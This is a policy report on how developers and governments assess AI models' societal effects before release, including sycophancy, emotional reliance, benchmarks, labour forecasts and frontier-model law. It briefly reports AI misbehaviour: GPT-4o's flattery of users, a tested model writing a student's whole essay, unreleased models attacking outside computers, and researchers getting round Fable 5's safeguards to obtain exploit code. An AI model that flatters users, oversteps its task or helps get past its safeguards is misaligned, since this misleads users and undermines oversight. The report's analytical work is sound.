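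The company then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had expected this update to be too subtle to need an announcement, and it promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

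OpenAI had foreseen the risk in general terms. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written rules for the model discouraged it. But OpenAI had not measured the risk, and it had no rule giving the testers' doubts enough weight to stop the launch. The episode gives some support to iterative deployment, because wide use exposed a fault within days that the review had missed. However, users could see the flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI still had the old version ready. A model that slowly made people worse at making decisions would not prompt as many complaints.

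### A warning that did not stop a release

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had identified a possible social consequence and released the product anyway. The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 warned that people might become emotionally reliant on the model, and that its voice could increase the risk. During early testing, OpenAI had seen users speak to it as if they had formed a bond, for instance by saying "This is our last day together." The card suggested that such relationships might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company and harm healthy relationships. It added that long use might change what people expect of each other, since users can interrupt the model whenever they like, which would be rude with a person.

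The voice mode was reaching paying subscribers around the time OpenAI published this, as Tom's Guide reported in *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’*. OpenAI said it intended to study the matter further.

The warning about emotional reliance could not have blocked the release under OpenAI's rules. The company scored models on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and would deploy only a model that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. It did not score emotional reliance, so even a tester who found much stronger evidence of attachment would have had no threshold to compare it with.

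Releasing the voice mode may still have been reasonable. The examples seemed harmless, a few months of testing could not show what years of use would do, and starting with subscribers limited the number of people affected. But the follow-up to the warning was weak, because OpenAI set no date in the card for further results and specified no finding that would lead it to restrict the feature. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-deployment checks.

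### The tests added in October 2025

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard testing for new models on 27 October 2025, almost fifteen months after the warning. It also added mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. It was already testing for suicide and self-harm.

For each subject, OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used software to grade the model's replies against OpenAI's written guides. It chose cases that existing models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. A model that scores 97% therefore follows OpenAI's guide nearly always in these conversations, but some psychiatrists might still find some of those replies unacceptable.

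The first results allow a rough comparison between the tests and real use. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, failures on the OpenAI tests fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance, while the company estimated that failures in actual ChatGPT traffic fell by 65% and 80%. The two sets of figures define failure somewhat differently, but the tests seem to have shown the right direction of change and overstated its size. Some overstatement is expected when a company selects test cases that its old model got wrong.

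OpenAI has since made the tests more like real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users held long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and adapted to its replies. Software then checked every reply instead of only the last. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance but significantly worse on self-harm. An online experiment with real users showed no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects. OpenAI released the model on 6 August 2026 and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

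As in April 2025, OpenAI gave encouraging results from users more weight than a warning from another test. This time the decision was easier to defend, because the online experiment measured bad replies as well as approval, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI did not report the experiment's size. Unless it was very large, finding no increase in bad replies is only weak reassurance.

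### ImpactBench

ImpactBench is the broadest simulated test of how chatbots treat people. A team led by the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley released it in October 2026. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues describe its 809 metrics in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Each metric covers a behaviour that is good or bad for the user, such as recommending professional help or making a value judgement on someone's behalf.

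For each metric, a model writes three situations, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. A simulated user with a hidden aim then talks to the model being tested, raising certain points at set moments so that every model faces the same critical turns. A judge model reads the whole conversation and labels whether the behaviour occurred. With 809 metrics, six scenarios per metric and ten models, this makes 48,540 conversations.

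The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviours in 16.3% of evaluations and often did the student's thinking. In one conversation, a model first asked for the student's own ideas but eventually supplied a complete essay. On physical health, models often gave useful information but also offered diagnoses or recommended medicines without a clinician. The ten models differed by 38.6 percentage points on avoiding harm and by only 15.9 on being helpful, so the choice of model seems to matter more for avoiding harm.

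Some of the lowest scores may partly reflect strict definitions. In emotional conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in 1.7% of evaluations, but a polite closing question might be enough to fail, depending on how the judge applies the metric.

MIT Media Lab checked the automated judge against an outside panel of people, whose majority view matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, or two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but the panel gave only 297 ratings and covered 18 of the 809 metrics, so most metrics have no outside check yet. Panel members also often disagreed with each other, and they found the examples adequate in 60.6% of assessments.

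### Why a simulated result is not an effect on people

ImpactBench's creators state that their scores are neither rates of behaviour in ordinary use nor measures of what happens to users. The gap is easiest to see in a simple formula. The share of users whom a particular behaviour harms is roughly

s × b × e

where s is the share of users who get into the situation, b is the chance that the model then behaves badly, and e is the chance that this leaves the person worse off. A simulation estimates b, usually under more pressure than most users apply.

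Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users turn to it for company and that it encourages dependence in half of those cases. A new version does so in only a quarter of cases, so its test score improves a lot. It is also warmer, and 5% of users now turn to it for company. If e stays the same, the share harmed rises from 0.010e to 0.0125e, an increase of a quarter, although the model behaves better in every test. (The numbers are invented.)

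Of the three values, e is the least known. A student who gets a finished essay may learn nothing, or may study it and write a better one next time. A model's reply can't show which will happen, and the simulated student has no real skills that could decline. ImpactBench also tests models without the memory, filters and instructions of a finished product, any of which could change how the models behave.

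*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024) proposes that evaluators design realistic scenarios and also measure how an interaction affects people. One way to measure the effect on learning would be to randomly assign people to models with high or low scores for supporting learning, then give everyone an exam without AI after a term. If the scores predicted the exam results, developers could use the benchmark with much more confidence. Until then, ImpactBench is more useful for finding behaviours to fix than for forecasting how many people they will harm.

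### A labour forecast from 2023

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs start from the tasks that make up those jobs. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) assessed which of the 19,265 tasks in a US government database of 1,016 occupations language models could speed up, using human raters and an early version of GPT-4. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so the study is an example of a developer examining possible effects on work around the time it released a model.

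They counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. For each occupation, E1 is the share of tasks that a language model could speed up this much by itself, and E2 is the share that would also need additional software. Three scores follow:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two in the first group and four in the second, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. Measured by β, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The results depend heavily on the measure. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but 49% did when the raters counted additional software and other kinds of generative AI.

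Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt the technology or whether it would replace or help workers. They also acknowledged that their raters knew more about AI than about most occupations. Because the method gave important and trivial tasks similar weight, it rated barbers as fairly exposed.

The forecast predicted well where people would use AI. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that 97% of observed use of Claude fell on tasks that the 2023 study had rated as feasible. The study had rated roughly half of all tasks as feasible, so a forecast with no information would have scored about 50%. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; updated November 2026) compared the scores with workers' own reports of using AI in 141 occupations. The correlation was 0.73, so the forecast accounts for a little over half of the variation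 in reported use between occupations.

Some of that success may come from identifying jobs that use a lot of software of any kind. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) examined a different exposure score in a survey of 5,762 workers. Accounting for their use of three other workplace technologies weakened the link between exposure and AI use by about a third.

The forecast was much less informative about how much people would use AI. Raters in 2023 judged 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs feasible for AI, but Claude covered only 33% in Anthropic's data. Raters had marked authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Even if a model can do such a task, the law, the software or the need for a human check may prevent people from using it.

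Exposure was an even worse guide to who would lose work. Dominski and colleagues compared occupations between early 2023 and early 2026 using their own exposure score, which rises as AI improves. Total employment did not change detectably in occupations where exposure had risen more, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the increase, which fits the payroll evidence on beginners. The losses were mainly among young office and customer service workers without degrees, while graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time work in the exposed occupations. Technical occupations, where AI had improved most, contributed little to the decline.

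Anyone who read the 2023 scores as a list of jobs at risk would therefore have worried too much about well-paid graduates, whose work the study rated as more exposed, and too little about young clerks. The newer estimates are also uncertain. Dominski and colleagues do not claim to have isolated AI's effect, and adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home can halve the estimated decline among young workers.

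Data on real use do not automatically give better forecasts. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared shares of Claude conversations at three dates with official projections of job growth. The relationship was positive at the first date and negative at the other two, and was never distinguishable from zero. The projections may also be wrong, but with a good measure the relationship should not reverse within months. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that different methods of measuring exposure to AI often reach contradictory conclusions. A developer could pick the method that gave the most comfortable answer, so a forecast is more credible if the developer publishes its method before knowing the result.

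### When each kind of consequence becomes visible

The best time to look for a consequence depends mostly on whether it arises within a conversation, builds up in a person, or passes between people.

| Where the consequence arises | Examples | Earliest good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | Flattery, confirming a delusion, a short-term change of opinion | Before release, from red-teaming, simulations and short trials |
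| In one person over weeks or months | Emotional reliance, weaker study skills | Staged access, with a comparison group on the old version |
| Between people, including non-users | Fewer jobs for beginners, distrust of the news | Wide use, with records that began before the release |

Developers have little excuse for missing common faults in the first row. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in April 2025, and it did so afterwards. Rare faults belong with the second row, even if each can occur in a single conversation, because it takes very many users to produce enough cases. Faults that depend on circumstances after launch belong there too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model relying on outdated information, a problem that may become apparent only in real use.

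Developers cannot simply extend staged access until the third kind of consequence appears. Suppose a company gives half the job applicants in a city an AI system that writes excellent applications. The other half will find it harder to get interviews. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if AI helps people find work, even if the total number of jobs has not changed. The company could learn more by releasing the system to whole cities or schools and comparing them with others that don't have it. But people, firms and news cross city boundaries, and a change in hiring could still take years to show up. For consequences of this kind, the most a developer can do before release is make a forecast that others can check and arrange for someone to collect the data.

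## What do governments require before release?

Hardly any law requires a developer to forecast how a new model will affect society. Most rules for frontier models deal with catastrophes and national security. Rules for particular uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding visa claims, deal mainly with the rights of the people affected. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

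| Rule | Trigger | Consequences covered | Who assesses | What is published | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Sale or supply in the EU; usually over 10²⁵ operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation; in principle, other large harms | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Summaries, where they help reduce risk | Developer; the Commission can demand restriction or recall |
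| EU AI Act, fundamental rights assessment (apparently from December 2027) | First use of certain high-risk systems | Rights of the people affected | Organisation using the system | Summary, if a public body uses it | Organisation using it; national regulators can intervene |
| EU Digital Services Act | New function with a critical impact on a very large platform's risks | Illegal content, rights, elections, public debate, health | Platform, with yearly outside audits | Report, after the audit | Platform; the Commission can order interim measures |
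| California, SB 53 | New model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophes | Developer | Safety framework and a report on each model | Developer only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Catastrophes | Developer | Safety framework and disclosures | Developer only |
| US testing agreements | Developer's consent | National security | Government | No general duty | Developer only |
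| US executive order of June 2026 | Developer's consent; advanced cyber abilities | Cybersecurity | Government | Nothing; the benchmarks are secret | Developer only, on paper |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal department starts using an automated decision system | Rights, health, economic interests, ecosystems | Department, with expert review at higher levels | Results of the questionnaire | Senior official or ministers, at higher levels |

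### The research exemption in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws, but it exempts most research. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on any other AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. A company training a chatbot for a hundred million people therefore has much the same exemption as a university research group until it releases the chatbot.

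A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold in the table, which can happen well before release. The Act's exemption for work before marketing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. It is unclear how this would apply to the summer 2026 experiments that MacCarthy and Beier described, in which unreleased models attacked other organisations' computers, because nobody had intended those attacks.

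### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add other models to this category, and in doing so may consider how many people and businesses use them. Few other legal provisions make a developer's duties depend on a model's reach as well as its capability.

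The developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", so in principle it covers most of the society-level effects this field studies.

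In practice, developers mostly follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For each new model, a signatory:

1. identifies the systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation
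2. looks for other risks that the model might pose
3. tests the model, usually with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff
4. decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it set earlier
5. sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time of release.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the developer goes ahead.

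The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared. By signing the Code, OpenAI agreed to assess a closely related risk for the European market. Outsiders can't easily check how well it does so, because the full reports go to the AI Office and developers need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk.

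Developers have much more freedom in the second step, where the Code's examples include public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company must examine cyberattacks every time, but it can look briefly at the concentration of power and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them with fines began on 2 August 2026, a date that the year's amendments did not change, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. The Commission can now require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but four months is too short to judge how readily it will use that power.

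### The postponed rules for hiring, credit and public services

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, whichever model they rely on. These include choosing whom to hire, marking exams, and deciding who gets benefits or a loan. Before selling a system for such a use, its maker will have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For most of these uses, makers can check their own compliance.

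Some of the organisations that use the systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how it could harm them, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. By this stage the organisations know the setting in which the system will be used, which is not known when the underlying model is released.

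The duty applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants has to tell the applicants and its staff about the system, but it doesn't have to assess the system's effect on their rights.

None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. It published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The fundamental rights assessment appears to move to December 2027 as well, since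 it is one of the duties for stand-alone systems. Agent Liability EU, another compliance site, read the proposal that way before the EU adopted it.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the requirements so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines first. That is a fair reason, because a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But a private company's system that is already on the market when the requirements take effect can generally stay there without meeting them until its maker changes the design significantly. Because of the delay, hiring software launched in November 2027 could escape the requirements for years.

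### Grok and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms rather than AI. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and children. This is probably the closest any current Western law comes to requiring an assessment of societal consequences before release.

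Its first big test for a chatbot concerns Grok, the xAI model built into the social network X. People had used Grok to turn photographs into sexualised images, often of women and minors, Jones (2026), in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*, reported. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two things it wanted to establish about Grok:

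- whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being
- whether X had prepared a special risk assessment of Grok's functions, and sent it to the Commission, before deploying them.

It is much easier to establish whether X sent a report before the launch than whether its assessment was good enough, which people can dispute for years. A duty to file something by a certain date may therefore be more effective than its modest content suggests, because a regulator can enforce it without first proving that the product caused harm.

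The harm was also easy to foresee. Apps that undress people in photographs were notorious before Grok could do this, and a few testers could probably have found the problem in an afternoon. But the Commission acted only after the images had spread, and said that the risks "seem to have materialised". Bellissens (2026) makes the same point about the timing in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

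The Act applied because X is a very large platform. If xAI had offered the same image generator only through its own small website, the site would have had no such duty. The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material showing child sexual abuse, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. A ban removes the need to weigh harms against benefits, but legislators can write one only for a harm they have already recognised.

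### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier (Goodwin, 2025). A California State Assembly committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach".

California's SB-53 relies on disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins, these companies' reports on new models cover capabilities, intended uses, the results of risk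 assessments, the work of outside evaluators and the measures taken to reduce risk.

Companies assess the risks from their internal use of their own models and send California's Office of Emergency Services only summaries of those assessments. California's rules therefore cover internal use, which is mostly exempt from the European rules.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The single-incident requirement excludes most societal consequences. For example, the definition would not cover sixty suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations,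 or the loss of 100,000 jobs.

Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a report or making a false statement about catastrophic risk, but it cannot block a release. The fine is small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Still, the law lets a court examine a company's published promises, which it could not do if those promises were purely voluntary.

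*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group of researchers, defends this approach. It argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a chance to check it, so that later laws can be based on better information. The report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to check what companies tell it. The argument is persuasive for the dangers that companies must report on, but less so for jobs or loneliness, because SB 53 will produce hardly any evidence about them.

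New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban and is similar to California's law. New York's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

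The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts RAISE with most other state AI laws and bills, which deal with bias, discrimination and consumer deception.

### Testing by agreement in Washington

The US government tests frontier models before release, but does so by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

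Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can then test what a model could do if someone removed its protections, which few outside evaluators can do before release. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. But they concern national security, and the public learns little from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

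On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that planned a more formal process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret benchmarks of models' ability to attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency would use these benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Within the same 60 days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

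The public would often wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may therefore decline to take part, that the criteria may be narrow, and that the review may be too short to find every risk. The framework also leaves a gap in covering societal consequences, because it would exclude a companion chatbot with a billion users if the chatbot had no hacking ability.

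### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government used another means of controlling models, an export control directive. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

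Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls in this way.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details, that the weakness was narrow, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

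Anthropic later tested its argument and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including much weaker ones already on sale, could write the same attack code. If so, the marginal risk was very small. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Both claims come from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute, and the government did not publish its evidence.

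*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them.

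Anthropic's staff, private testers, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said at the launch that no safeguard would be perfect. But the parties had apparently not agreed on how serious a weakness would justify withdrawing the model, so they had to argue about it after hundreds of millions of people had access. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such weaknesses on four criteria: how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they unlock it for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find.

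### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only as a limited preview. About 20 government-approved companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

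OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI went along with it as the quickest route to a wide release. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI planned that release for 9 July. The preview therefore delayed the public launch by 13 days.

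As with GPT-2, a few partners got access first while testing continued, but this time the government had a say in who took part, and its concern was cybersecurity. Thirteen days of use by 20 companies could reveal a weakness in the filters, but little about the model's effect on work or people's beliefs.

### Licensing without a licence

Some observers think the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, used the phrase "de facto" licensing and pointed out that the administration had not yet released its framework. The public did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

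Conner set out the argument at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August. It was officially voluntary, but every developer had just watched the government take a rival's best model off the market. After that, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and in July it reportedly gave permission for a wide launch. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

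The commentators at Just Security argued that a compulsory permit would need a basis in statute and that courts would quickly block one without it. This may be right about a formal permit, but in June the government used export control powers it already had. Anthropic complied the same day, and the dispute was over in less than three weeks. A company that depends on federal contracts, or is about to sell shares to the public, has strong reasons not to sue.

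"Licensing" seems a fair description of how the government handled these two releases. It is less clear that a settled licensing system exists, since there have been only two cases, both in one month, and the rules remain secret. In one respect the arrangement is worse than ordinary licensing, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of rules and of checks on the president.

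### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the best-established rule that ties the depth of an assessment to the expected consequences, and it applies to the government's own systems. Since April 2020, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system that makes, or helps to make, administrative decisions about people. The requirement resembles the scheme that Reisman and colleagues proposed for public agencies in 2018, but it lacks their public comment period.

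The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision. They also estimate how the decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and the sustainability of an ecosystem, how long the effects would last, and whether they would be reversible.

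Each answer earns points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Basic notice and explanation |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible | Review by an outside expert or other qualified reviewer |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision; the department's most senior official approves the system |
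| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | As level III, but with more review and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system for deciding grant applications scores 55%, which puts it at level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which moves it to level II, where a machine may make the final decision. This rewards departments for reducing risk. But the officials who fill in the form want the project to go ahead, so they have a reason to rate their precautions generously.

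Departments must publish the results, so researchers can look for missing ones. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues compiled a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when the government's website held fewer than twenty assessments. The gap overstates how often departments broke the rule, because many of the tools, such as translation software, don't make decisions about anyone, and others predate the rule. No published figure shows how many systems needed an assessment and didn't get one. Publication seems to have worked mainly for systems that departments had already identified as falling under the rule.

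The directive does not apply to companies. ChatGPT did not need a Canadian assessment before its release, but a government department would need one before using it to decide benefit claims.

### Employment, public debate and the concentration of power

On employment, the rules mostly deal with how individual workers are treated. From December 2027, the AI Act will cover systems used to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss people. This could help a qualified woman whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, but not a graduate who can't find a job because companies now use AI for beginners' work, since no system has judged that graduate. None of the rules in the table requires developers to estimate how many jobs a model will change or remove. The Code of Practice lists economic security among its examples, which developers could interpret to include employment, but they don't have to.

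Existing rules cover public debate better, and nearly all of them are European. The Digital Services Act covers civic discourse and elections on large platforms, and the Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation by models. The AI Act will also treat systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. These rules might have caught a fabricated campaign speech that spread on X, but they would probably miss a slow decline in people's trust in the news, which no single product causes. China also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion. That rule protects the government's control over public debate, so it is a poor model for countries that want assessment to protect citizens.

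Concentration of power gets the least attention. Only the Code of Practice mentions it by name, as an example of a risk that a developer may need to consider. A company is a poor judge of whether it is becoming too powerful. The American arrangement may add to the problem, because a few officials can use secret criteria to influence who gets the most capable models first. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the framework stays secret.

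## What stronger expectations are proposed, and who would carry them out?

In July 2026 the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three wanted bodies that could set standards, certify that developers met them, and limit access to systems that seemed too dangerous. They each cited threats to national security. The table compares the plans that followed with two proposals from outside the companies.

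| Proposal | What it would assess | Who would assess | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | Major risks, especially to national security | A new body that the industry pays for | Up to 30 days before release | None at first; later, models would have to pass to enter the US market |
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked October 2026 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Periodically | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
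| Amodei's legislation plan, November 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, other national security risks | Developers, government agencies, licensed and embedded evaluators | From the start of training or internal use | Government could block release, training and internal use |
| The UK's Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human oversight, risks and incidents, beneficial use | Independent checkers | Not settled | None announced |
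| Reuel and colleagues' reforms, 2025 | Social impact, mostly at the base level | Developers and outside researchers | At release and afterwards | None |

### A standards body paid for by the industry

Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private watchdog that the American securities industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted the new body to start work before the end of the year. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Once the assessment proved "effective and robust", in Hassabis' words, quoted by SiliconANGLE, models would have to pass it before deployment in the American market. Companies would also work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. Semafor's *DeepMind's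 Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it discovered major risks.

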